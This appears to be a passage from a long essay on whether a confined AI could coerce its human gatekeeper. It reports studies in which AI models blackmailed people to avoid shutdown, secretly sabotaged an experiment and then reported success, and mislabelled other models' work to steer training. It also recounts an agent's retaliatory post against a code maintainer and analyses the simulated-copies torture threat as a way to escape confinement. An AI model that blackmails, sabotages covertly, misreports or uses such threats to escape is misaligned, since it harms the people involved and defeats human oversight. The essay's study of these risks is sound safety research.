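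The researchers admitted that the set-up was artificial. They wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real settings usually offer better alternatives (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). They had also seen no agentic misalignment in real use. But they argued that the similar behaviour of models from competing companies suggested a risk common to AI agents rather than a fault in one company's training. They also expected companies to give agents specific goals and wide access to private information, and agents with goals will sometimes meet obstacles.

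The agreement between models counts against the idea that Claude was peculiar, but it is otherwise weaker evidence than it may look. All of the models received nearly the same script and had learned from similar human writing, so they could have shared a tendency to play out a familiar plot.

The objection is also weaker for a confined AI than for an office assistant. An office assistant can usually ask somebody else or find another way to do its job, but a confined AI that wants to get out depends by design on a gatekeeper, and it has few other options if she refuses. It can still argue, though. The system card reports that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision, and the researchers had to close off that route to get the 84%. A gatekeeper might therefore expect an AI like Claude Opus 4 to plead before it threatens.

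### Training the behaviour away

Anthropic later investigated why its models had resorted to blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They thought that when the model was given an email account and a crisis, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

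The explanation partly supports the critics, since a model that acts like a villain because its situation resembles a villain's story may not have any lasting wish to survive. It is less reassuring to a gatekeeper, because an AI being refused its freedom is also a familiar story, and the model could act like a villain there too.

Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways of closing the gap. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs across three tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing people for crimes. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations like those in the tests had little effect. Training worked much better when the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values. The team produced these examples by adding instructions that encouraged such reasoning, then removed the instructions before training.

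The most efficient method used examples that hardly resembled the tests. In them, a person facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The AI faces no dilemma of its own and takes no action. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well.

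| Training added | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of good behaviour in similar situations | Average of three tests | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples with ethical reasoning | Average of three tests | 22% | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | Average of three tests | 22% | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | Average of three tests | 22% | about 1% |
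| Documents about the constitution, and stories | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

The advice method needed about 3 million tokens (word fragments), compared with about 85 million for the largest set of examples resembling the tests. Its success depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude revised each answer to better fit the constitution, the model still misbehaved in 19% of runs.

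Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding the outputs its trainers want, also worked better when the researchers varied the training situations. When they added descriptions of tools the model didn't need to chats containing harmful requests, the model's scores on the blackmail test and similar tests improved somewhat faster.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for agentic misalignment. How reassuring such a score is depends on how the model was trained. Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on situations built to resemble the tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. Training of this kind can remove the evidence of a wider problem without fixing it.

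Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that even Opus 4.5's score covers only the situations Anthropic tested. The team ran most of its experiments on two models whose training data predated the 2025 study, so that the data could not include descriptions of the scenario. Newer models may well have been trained on such descriptions, and may recognise the scenario.

### Failures that remain

In a follow-up to the 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in more recent models. In simulations, agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, gave false labels to other models' work, and coached people to disclose confidential information. None of these cases involved an AI blackmailing someone for its own ends, but in one related run Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail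 a fellow board member over a vote. An AI may therefore take part in coercion without pursuing a goal of its own.

The secret changes to code suggest that an AI might act covertly instead of making threats. In that scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for a research team and objected to an experiment that would alter an AI's ability to report on itself. It reasoned that the team would notice and restart the job if it cancelled it openly, so it replaced a file to make the experiment run without doing anything, then reported success. It intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. The other models never intervened secretly, except for Kimi K2.6 in one run, although many did so openly. A threat reveals that an AI is hostile and gives the gatekeeper a chance to respond. An AI with a hidden route to its goal therefore has good reason to stay silent, so the absence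 of threats is weak evidence that a confined AI accepts its confinement.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models, because they were searching for failures, adjusted the scenarios to particular models, and ran each model only 20 times. The output from 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs also included a remark that the model might be in a test.

The false labels matter to developers who might use one AI to watch another for threats. The researchers asked models to judge whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions. In each transcript, the AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was "no". Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 85.6% of the time when it was told that a "no" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, but only 16.7% of the time when it was told that a "yes" would have that effect. An AI monitor may therefore report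 inaccurately to influence what happens after its report. The wrong answers became much rarer when the researchers defined the labels more strictly.

Later training can also weaken good behaviour that earlier training produced. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a constitution with rules against causing harm, lying and gaming evaluations. The constitution also had rules in favour of America and certain cheeses, which made it easy to check how much the model had absorbed. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded it for answering dangerous requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

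The original model, which had not learned the constitution, went from 8% to 82% harmful answers in 60 steps of this training. The models that had learned it reached 60% by then, but after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original model. They still remembered their rules, but before 92% of their harmful answers they argued that the rules did not apply, in one case because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model made such arguments before only 34% of its harmful answers.

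After this training, every model also took harmful actions more often in the agentic misalignment test, although the training had not rewarded those actions. Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between constitutions that gave reasons for their rules and one that gave none. This fits poorly with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that reasons matter, though the two teams used different models and methods. Khursheed and colleagues studied only one small model, and they rewarded misbehaviour far more directly than any developer would intend to. Still, a gatekeeper who hears that an AI scored zero for blackmail has reason to ask how its developers have trained it since that test.

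### The matplotlib case

In February 2026 an AI agent apparently attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used programming library for drawing charts. An account called crabby-rathbun, also known as MJ Rathbun, had proposed a change that promised a small gain in speed. Willison (2026) thought the proposal was clearly the work of an AI, and that the account seemed to run on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI agent wide permissions and tools. According to PC Gamer, Shambaugh rejected the change because the task was reserved for human contributors.

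The account responded with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh. The post, which 404 Media quotes, claimed that he had rejected the code only because he did not want AI agents to contribute, and accused him of "gatekeeping". The agent put a hostile interpretation on a decision he had made in public, so keeping private facts from an AI does not fully protect the people who deal with it.

By the definition used here, the post was not a threat when it appeared. The account had not told Shambaugh beforehand that it would attack him if he rejected the code, so he could not have avoided the harm by complying. PC Gamer calls the post retaliation, while Lynch and colleagues describe it as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. Coercion is possible, because the agent sent him the link in reply to the rejection, and he might have inferred that a reversal would end the attacks. The post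 would then be an unspoken threat of further harm. But the words the press quoted are a complaint and contain no offer to stop, so retaliation seems the safer description.

Retaliation can still influence other people. A maintainer who has heard about Shambaugh may hesitate to reject the next agent's code, much as the chain store's price wars deterred later competitors. This can happen even if the agent didn't plan it, and a different agent could benefit.

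The agent also could not easily have undone the damage. The news site Ars Technica covered the story in an article containing invented quotations from Shambaugh, which 404 Media attributes to AI. The site later withdrew the article. Once damaging claims have spread, an offer to take them down is worth much less to the victim.

It is unclear how far the agent acted alone. Willison thought it was autonomous enough to have responded to the rejection with its own post. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, noted soon afterwards that the account was still active and that nobody had come forward as its owner. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026) uses "allegedly" when describing the agent's part. 404 Media was also cautious, because people had recently passed off their own activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as the work of AIs. A person might have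 written the post, ordered it, or given the agent a combative personality and left it to run. In the last case, the attack would still be the agent's own act, but we would learn less from it about how agents behave by default.

### Making a threat and carrying it out

The 2025 tests show that some AI models will threaten people when they have a motive, a secret, a channel and few alternatives. They give a gatekeeper much less evidence about *d*, the chance that an AI carries out its threat after a refusal. The study counted a run as blackmail once the model sent a threatening email. To estimate *d*, researchers would have to reply as Johnson, refuse the demand, and watch what the model did next.

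The result is hard to guess. A model that expects to be wiped at 5 p.m. cannot save the secret for later, so it lacks the usual reason for keeping quiet. But it also gains nothing by publishing, unless the scandal would stop the wipe, for example by getting Johnson suspended. To publish, it would have to send the emails before the deadline or arrange for them to go out after its deletion.

Models in the study would also do harm as well as threaten it, but in different circumstances. Claude Sonnet 3.6 exposed the affair without making a demand. In a scenario the researchers called "extremely contrived", Johnson was in mortal danger in a server room, and most of the models cancelled the alert that would have brought help. His death would have prevented their replacement, so the harm directly served their purpose. Willingness to do harm that serves a purpose is poor evidence that a model would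 carry out a threat that has already failed, when the harm is no longer useful.

These experiments also did not measure whether a model could commit itself to publishing and convince its victim of that commitment. A model that only pretended to be committed would have scored just as high. Johnson still had reason to take the threat seriously, because the model plainly knew about the affair and could send email. A gatekeeper whose AI threatens to torture simulated copies of her has no such evidence, since the ability to read and write email does not show that a model can simulate a person.

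## The simulation threat and whether the gatekeeper could be a copy

In Stuart Armstrong's 2010 scenario, the confined AI has no secret to reveal and does not need to escape before it can hurt anyone. It makes its threat in three steps:

1. Unless the gatekeeper releases it, it will create several million conscious copies of her inside its computer and torture each one for what will feel like a thousand years.
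2. It will start all the copies in exactly the situation she was in five minutes ago and give them every experience she has had since. The torture will begin only if they decide not to release it.
3. How certain is she that she is outside the computer?

At the first step, the AI is threatening other people. A gatekeeper who cares only about herself can ignore this, and a kinder one can weigh the copies' suffering against the harm a freed AI might do to everyone else. At the second step, the copies have her memories, her view of the room and the words on her screen, so each believes that she is the real gatekeeper. At the third step, the AI asks a question that leads the gatekeeper to notice that she believes this too, on the same grounds. If she is a copy, the AI can torture her for refusing, so even a selfish gatekeeper has something to fear.

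The second step also changes what sets off the torture. At first, the copies suffer if the original refuses. After the second step, what happens to each copy depends on her own answer:

| | She agrees to release the AI | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| She is the original | The AI goes free | The AI stays confined and cannot hurt her |
| She is a copy | Nothing changes outside the computer, and the AI spares her | The AI tortures her |

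Only the original gatekeeper can release the AI, and the AI cannot torture her. A copy can save herself from torture by saying "yes", but this does not release the AI because she has no control over the real computer. The threat therefore works only if the original acts on a fear of torture that she would not have if she knew she was not a copy.

The first question is what the gatekeeper should believe. What she should do also depends on decision theory, because her copies are likely to choose as she does. She might well doubt that the copies exist, but this section assumes for now that they do.

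### Dr. Evil

The philosopher Adam Elga described a similar threat earlier, in his 2004 paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force writes that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and he is reading the same message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't. It begins the message "Dear Sir" and apologises for not using a name, since a name would tell the reader which of the two he was.

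Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages. A gatekeeper has no such assurance about an AI. Dr. Evil might reason that he is certain he is Dr. Evil, that Dup is equally certain but wrong, and that he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. Elga thinks this reasoning is mistaken. He argues that Dr. Evil, once he has read the message, should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil, and ought to surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

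Dr. Evil's doubt concerns a self-locating belief, which is a belief about who, where or when one is, rather than what the world is like. He could know everything about both battlestations and still not know which one he was in. Elga takes a simpler example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which a man called O'Leary spends the night in the locked trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at 1:00, he can't tell from anything he sees or remembers which awakening it is, so he should be unsure of the time.

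O'Leary's case suggests that the copies need not exist at the same time as the gatekeeper. If the AI runs its copies through today's conversation next week, their experience will match the gatekeeper's today, so she can wonder whether it is already next week and she is one of the copies.

### The indifference principle

Elga uses the idea of a predicament to say how a person in this position should divide her credence. A predicament, which philosophers also call a centred world, is the situation of being a certain person at a certain time in a possible world with every detail filled in. Two predicaments are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people in them could not tell them apart by their experiences or apparent memories. Elga's indifference principle is that similar predicaments deserve equal credence.

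The principle applies only to situations within the same world, so it does not support more familiar sceptical doubts, such as the worry that you are a brain in a vat, with a computer feeding you false experiences. Everything would seem just as it does now, but the world would be very different from the one you believe in, and the principle does not tell you how to divide your credence between different worlds. Elga calls it absurd to think that the vat deserves as much credence as ordinary life merely because the two would feel the same. He thinks it reasonable to be strongly biased against the vat from the start.

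He allows no such bias when you already accept that the world contains other people in your state. He illustrates this with a story the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that their experiences come from a program labelled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If the man is confident that some of the brains are having experiences just like his, he should seriously consider that he is one of them. If there are a great many such brains, he should be confident that he is one.

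A gatekeeper can therefore doubt as much as she likes that the AI has made copies of her, because that is a question about what the world contains. But if she accepts that the copies exist, the principle determines how confident she should be that she is one of them.

### The argument from the coin

Elga argues for his principle with three versions of an experiment on a man called Al, who knows the plan before he goes to sleep.

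- **Duplication.** Researchers make a duplicate of Al while he sleeps. In the morning, Al and the duplicate wake up with indistinguishable experiences.
- **Toss and Duplication.** The researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They make the duplicate however it lands, and both men wake up.
- **Coma.** The researchers toss the coin and make the duplicate, but let only one man wake. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate goes into a coma. If it lands tails, the duplicate wakes and Al goes into a coma.

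In Toss and Duplication, the coin has no effect on the duplication, so Al should be just as confident that he is Al as he would be without it. Elga adds the coin because its probability is known, and he can use it to work out the probability that is in dispute. He makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes up in Toss and Duplication:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. On the supposition that he is Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%, because the toss has nothing to do with who he is.
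3. On the supposition that *either* he is Al and the coin landed heads *or* he is the duplicate and it landed tails, his credence in heads should also be 10%.

"Al and tails" is nine times as likely as "Al and heads" by claim 2, and so is "duplicate and tails" by claim 3. The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely. Tails has a total probability of 90%, so each has 45%. "Al and heads" has a ninth of that, 5%, which leaves 5% for "duplicate and heads".

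| | Heads | Tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| He is the duplicate | 5% | 45% | 50% |

Claim 3 is the controversial one, and Elga uses Coma to support it. A man who wakes up in Coma knows that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, which is exactly what the claim supposes. To connect the two experiments, Elga imagines the researchers letting both men wake and putting one into a coma five minutes later. The man still awake has then learned the same thing. Shortening the delay to thirty seconds, and then to nothing, should not change what he believes about the coin.

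Al went to sleep with a credence of 10% in heads. According to Elga, waking up doesn't change his information about the toss, so his credence should stay at 10%. If that is right, claim 3 is true, and Al should divide his credence evenly between being Al and being the duplicate.

### From one duplicate to a million

Elga extends the argument to any pair of similar predicaments, even when the person is also unsure about many other things. He asks what she should believe supposing she is in one of the two. If there are *N* copies of the gatekeeper, she could be any of *N* + 1 people, counting the original. She should give any two of these possibilities equal credence, so she should give all of them equal credence, and the credences must add up to 1. Her credence should therefore be 1/(*N* + 1) that she is the original and *N*/(*N* + 1) that she is a copy.

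| Number of copies (*N*) | Credence in being a copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

Nine copies are enough to make the gatekeeper 90% confident that she is one, and going from one million to ten million would raise her confidence by less than one in a million. But ten times as many copies would mean ten times as much torture, so the AI can keep increasing the pressure on a gatekeeper who pities the copies for as long as it has computing power to spare. A gatekeeper who fears only for herself has at most one person's torture to consider, however many copies there are.

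Copies of the gatekeeper count towards *N* only if their experience matches hers. Suppose the AI runs a million copies, but all except four have heard a telephone ring that never rang in the original's office. A gatekeeper who has heard no telephone could be the original or one of those four, so her credence in being a copy should be 80%.

The formula also implies that Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each having his experiences and each facing torture if it surrendered. When the message arrived, he would have been confident that he was one of those brains and would have refused to surrender. The Force could have prepared thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil could have answered with millions. Elga called this a "brain race" and disliked the idea that the Earth's survival could depend on who won it.

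If a gatekeeper's employers had the technology, they could also make copies of her and reward those that refused to release the AI. If the AI ran *N* copies and they ran *M*, her credence in being one of the AI's copies would fall to *N*/(*N* + *M* + 1). If the AI ran a million copies and her employers ran nine million, it would be about 10%. It seems absurd that safety should depend on who can make more copies, but this is not clearly a fault in the indifference principle. The mistake might instead be letting the threat decide what the gatekeeper does.

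### Trusting one's memories

The gatekeeper may object that she remembers growing up, applying for her job and walking into the building that morning, and that no copy did any of those things. People should generally trust their memories, so she may argue that she should trust hers and conclude that she is the original.

Elga replies that other beliefs can undermine your reason to trust a memory. If you don't remember anyone tickling you in the last five minutes, that is normally good evidence that nobody did. But it would be no evidence if you were sure that you immediately forget being tickled. Similarly, O'Leary has no memory of an earlier awakening, but he knows that he would have none at 2:00 either. A gatekeeper who is sure that the copies exist knows that they all remember her childhood without having lived it, so her own memory of it doesn't show that she is the one who did.

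The gatekeeper can still use her memories as evidence. Elga thinks that Dr. Evil can accept his memories as an accurate record of what happened to Dr. Evil, while doubting that those things happened to him. Elga compares this with receiving a transplanted memory of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. You could be confident that somebody once held the bear, and equally confident that it was not you. He assumes that the technology can copy memories but cannot invent them. If the AI could invent memories, the gatekeeper could rely on hers less, because nobody may have lived the life she remembers.

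Trusting memories leads to a strange result in Coma. Al has trouble falling asleep because the coin will probably land tails, which would put him in a coma. If the man who wakes up ought to trust his memories of being Al, he should conclude that the coin landed heads and be relieved. Yet Al can foresee the night before that whoever wakes up will reason this way however the coin lands. Elga also rejects a compromise in which the memories count for a little and raise the man's credence in heads slightly above 10%.

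There is a more principled way to defend the memories. Weatherson (2005) points out in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that Elga assumes people with indistinguishable experiences have the same evidence. Externalist philosophers deny this. On Timothy Williamson's view, a person's evidence depends on what she knows. The original gatekeeper knows that she has hands, while a simulated copy only seems to. The original's evidence can therefore rule out her being a copy, even though a copy would insist that her own evidence did the same.

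Weatherson does not offer this as a refutation, because Elga would reject Williamson's view. The view also gives little help to someone deciding how to answer the AI. It implies that the original may be right to be confident, but a copy who reasoned the same way would be just as confident and would refuse, and the AI would torture her.

### Whether the argument is circular

*A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2021) rejects Elga's statement that Al's information about the toss is unchanged when he wakes in Coma. Before he slept, he was certain he was Al, and he has lost that certainty. He has also learned that the result of the toss depends on who he is. If he thinks he is probably Al, he should think the coin probably landed heads, or at least that heads is more likely than he thought before.

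They show this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence in the light of new information. Let *a* be Al's credence that he is Al when he wakes up in Toss and Duplication. His credence in heads if he wakes up in Coma should then be

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

The numerator is the probability that he is Al and the coin landed heads. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that he is the duplicate and the coin landed tails, which is the only other case in which he could be awake.

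| Credence that he is Al (*a*) | Credence in heads on waking in Coma |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 91.7% |

The answer is 10% only when *a* is 50%. Anyone who says that Al's credence in heads should stay at 10% is therefore assuming that Al already gives equal credence to being Al and being the duplicate, which is what Elga set out to prove. If Al starts from another value of *a* and works backwards from the matching credence in heads, he recovers the value he started with and never runs into a contradiction.

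Elga told Azhar and colleagues by email that he could avoid the circularity by treating claim 3 as a premise, if the claim is plausible in its own right. They agreed, but did not find the claim plausible apart from the indifference principle.

A long series of trials seems to favour Elga. If the researchers ran Coma a thousand times, the coin would land heads about 100 times, so about 100 of the people who woke up would be originals and 900 would be duplicates. If they all started with *a* at 90%, they would all think heads was as likely as tails, though only a tenth of them would have woken after heads. But this way of scoring their beliefs gives originals and duplicates the same weight, and anyone who doubts the indifference principle can object to that, so the trials make the principle more attractive but don't prove it.

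Azhar and colleagues accept the principle anyway. They think it is reasonable for Al to treat the two possibilities as equally likely if he has no reason to favour either. They even agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his evil plans. Their criticism means that a gatekeeper could reject *N*/(*N* + 1) without contradicting herself, but it gives her no reason to do so.

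### Ignorance without a number

Weatherson's main objection is that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty, a distinction Weatherson takes from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces risk because she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain, because nobody has good grounds for an exact probability. Weatherson thinks Al's identity is uncertain in this sense. The indifference principle requires Al to turn his ignorance into a precise probability and act on it.

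Weatherson would let a person's credence be a range rather than a single number. Al could give "I am Al" a range of 40% to 60%, 20% to 80%, or even 0% to 100%, and give "I am the duplicate" the same range. He would then treat the two possibilities alike without putting either at 50%.

Weatherson uses a horse race to explain what this means for Coma. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this, but knows nothing about the horses. At first, her credence that Mack rolled a two is one in six. Then she hears a party next door and realises that Mack has won. She now knows that he rolled a two if and only if horse number two won the race, and she has no idea how likely that horse was to win. Her precise credence about the die becomes as vague as her credence about the horse. When Al wakes up in Coma, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. His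 credence in heads should therefore become as vague as his credence about who he is. Elga is right that Al has no reason to raise or lower his credence, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to keep it at exactly 10%.

On this view, a gatekeeper no longer has to accept *N*/(*N* + 1) as the probability that she is a copy. But if her range of probabilities runs from 0% to 100%, it stays the same whether there is one copy or a million, so the AI would gain nothing by making more. This is hard to believe, since a million copies seem to give her much more reason than one to doubt who she is. A wide range would not free her from the threat either, because it includes probabilities near 100%. If she planned for the worst case, she would be at least as frightened as Elga's formula would make her.

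Weatherson also argues that the principle leads to incoherent beliefs. In one of his stories, Dr. Evil tells Morgan that he has made infinitely many duplicates of her and numbered them, starting with 0 for the original. He has also made them immortal, and every fifty years he wipes their memories and adds one to a tally of the wipes. Morgan wonders whether her serial number is at least as large as her tally.

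Suppose her serial number is 57. It is at least as large as only 58 possible tallies, 0 to 57, and smaller than infinitely many others. If she treats all tallies as equally likely, the probability that her serial number is at least as large as the tally is zero, and the same is true for any other serial number. But suppose she starts with the tally instead, and it is 68. Only 68 possible serial numbers are smaller than the tally, and infinitely many are at least as large. If she treats all serial numbers as equally likely, the probability is 1. She gets opposite answers depending on which number she considers first.

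A defender of the indifference principle can avoid the contradiction only by giving up another attractive rule. Under that rule, if one of several possibilities must be true, and a claim would have the same probability whichever one was true, then the claim has that probability. Weatherson finds this rule more plausible than the indifference principle. He does not consider this decisive, partly because the mathematician Bruno de Finetti had his own reasons for rejecting the related axiom of standard probability theory.

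Another of Weatherson's cases does not require infinitely many people to exist. Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture him if it lands on six. Otherwise, he will release Odysseus for now, make two duplicates of him, tell them the same story and roll again. After each roll that isn't a six, he makes two duplicates of each person in the latest group. When a six comes up, he tortures the latest group. If a six never comes up, he tortures everyone. Odysseus thinks his chance of torture is one in six, since it depends on a fair die. But if there is only ever one Odysseus, Dr. Evil tortures him, and he tortures two out of three or four out of seven if there are more rolls. Whatever the total, he tortures more than half, so the indifference principle seems to put the chance above 50%.

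These puzzles arise only if the number of duplicates has no upper limit. A gatekeeper can set a limit, because any computer has finite memory. Once the number of possibilities is finite, different ways of dividing them up cannot give conflicting answers. Weatherson's cases therefore count against the indifference principle as a universal rule of reason, but they do not show that a gatekeeper would contradict herself by using it.

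### The same threat against an AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "anthropic capture" covers a similar threat aimed at an AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a hostile AI might use it to control another AI that works as an assistant. The hostile AI would say it planned to simulate millions of copies of the assistant in its present situation and punish those that disobeyed. The assistant would then be unsure whether it was one of the simulations. Clymer and colleagues call this a speculative way that using rewards and penalties to keep AI systems in line could fail.

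Using an AI as the gatekeeper, so that no human can be frightened into releasing the confined AI, might make the simulation threat more practical. To simulate an AI gatekeeper, the confined AI would need only a copy of the gatekeeper's program and a record of what it had read, whereas to simulate a human it would have to reconstruct that person's mind.

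## Whether the AI could make the copies and prove it

The gatekeeper has only the AI's word that copies of her exist, and the AI has a motive to lie, whereas Dr. Evil can trust the message he receives. Her credence that the copies exist, *p*, should depend on whether the AI has enough computing power to run a human mind, whether it knows enough about her to copy hers, and whether a simulated person would feel anything.

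### Computing power

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ FLOPS (arithmetical operations per second), depending on how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, still calls the requirement "radically uncertain", because nobody knows which details matter.

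The AI data centre with the most computing power is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* puts its power at the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second (FLOPS), so the whole site could in theory reach about 10²¹ FLOPS.

| FLOPS needed for one brain | Copies Colossus 2 could run at normal speed |
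|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | about 1.1 million |
| 10¹⁸ | about 1,100 |
| 10²¹ | 1 |
| 10³⁰ | about a billionth of one |

Armstrong's AI threatened to torture several million copies for a thousand years each. Even at the lowest estimate, Colossus 2 would need about 900 years to do this to one million copies, and somebody would probably switch it off first. At the same estimate, it would need only about an hour to carry out a smaller threat, such as putting a million copies through a five-minute conversation and an hour of torture.

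These figures overstate what the AI could do, because they assume the chips always work at full speed. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that large brain simulations spend much of their time waiting for data. Processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, but the speed at which chips exchange data has grown only 1.4-fold.

Zanichelli and colleagues also worked out two simplified cases and found that simulating a human brain would take a large cluster of chips, but no larger than the biggest AI companies already have. Another team has used 14,000 graphics chips to run a model on the scale of a human brain. However, both simplified cases leave out the lasting changes in the brain that store new memories. A copy of the gatekeeper that could not form memories would have trouble following the AI's threat or fearing it.

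The limits may not last. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Reaching the highest estimate would take another 30 doublings, or about 17 years if this pace continued, which is unlikely.

A confined AI would have only the computer its developers gave it. At the lowest estimate of the computing power a brain needs, a server with eight H100s could run eight copies at normal speed. If a brain needs ten times as much, the server could not run even one. The AI could still run copies slowly, which they would not notice, or one after another, since those count towards *N* as much as copies that run together. At the lowest estimate, the server could take about 840,000 copies through the same five minutes in a year, if it spent no time torturing them. The gatekeeper can prevent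 this by switching the server off before the AI runs the copies.

### Information about the gatekeeper

To copy somebody's brain, researchers would first have to map it. They would preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice, and trace the neurons from one to the next. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, which would take more than two billion one-terabyte drives to store. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimetre. It contains some 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked the tracing of 104 of them.

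The procedure also destroys the brain. If it is the only way to copy someone, a gatekeeper who is still alive has no copies yet. She could still be a copy made after the original died, but whoever made it would have had to remove everything the original learned after today's conversation.

A map of a brain's connections would not be enough to copy it. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука about running a brain from its wiring diagram, explains that such a map shows which neurons touch and in how many places, but not how strong the signal is at each contact or how learning changes it. In 2024 researchers published a map of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. A team at Berkeley turned it into a working model by giving every neuron the same firing threshold and timing,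 since nobody could measure them all. The model correctly predicted that sensing sugar would make the fly extend its proboscis, but only some of its more detailed predictions held when the researchers tested them on live flies.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company hoped to emulate a mouse within two years but had not released the link between brain and body, which was the new part of its work.

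A confined AI would be more likely to reconstruct the gatekeeper from things she has written. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a person's outward behaviour, from an emulation, which reproduces the brain processes that cause it. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that produced it. If you asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make up an answer.

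This does not give the gatekeeper an easy way to test whether she is a copy. She can recall a childhood secret that she has never told anyone, but a conscious copy would find an invented secret just as convincing. Rolling a die where the AI cannot see it would not help either, because every copy would also see a die land. Crude copies do weaken the argument of the previous section, however. If the AI had to invent most of her past, its copies' memories would not match hers, and she could not use the indifference principle to work out how likely she was to be one of them.

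### Predicting an answer without making a copy

Language models can already predict some of what a particular person will say. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a standard social survey as that person would. The model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

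Other tests have gone less well. In a 2025 study, Tianyi Peng and colleagues compared people with their "digital twins", language models given detailed information about each person. Across 164 measures, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Predicting whether the gatekeeper will release it is easier for an AI than recreating her experience, because it needs to predict only one answer. If most gatekeepers refuse, the AI could often be right just by assuming that she will too. It would not need to know what her office looks like or what she feels as she types. An AI that correctly predicts her replies has therefore given her almost no evidence that it can recreate her experience.

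If the AI could run faithful copies of the gatekeeper, it would have a better use for them than threatening her. It could try thousands of arguments on the copies and use whichever one most often got it released. She might wonder why such an AI would resort to a threat. Perhaps the threat worked best on the copies, but an AI that cannot make copies could write the same message.

### Whether a copy would feel anything

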